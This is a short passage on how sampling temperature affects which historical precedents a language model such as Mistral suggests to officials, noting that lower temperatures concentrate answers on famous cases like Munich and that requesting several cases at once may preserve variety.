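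Lowering the temperature made Mistral less warlike, but it could also worsen a model's reliance on famous cases. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the model's probabilities before rescaling them, as preference training did in the earlier example. If each case were a single answer, Munich's share would rise as much as it did there, and at a temperature near zero the model would give an official almost no other precedent.

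Officials may be able to avoid that trade-off between variety and quality. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for several poems at once gave a better balance of the two than asking for one, at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. If the same is true of precedents, an official could keep the temperature fairly low and ask for five cases in a single answer.
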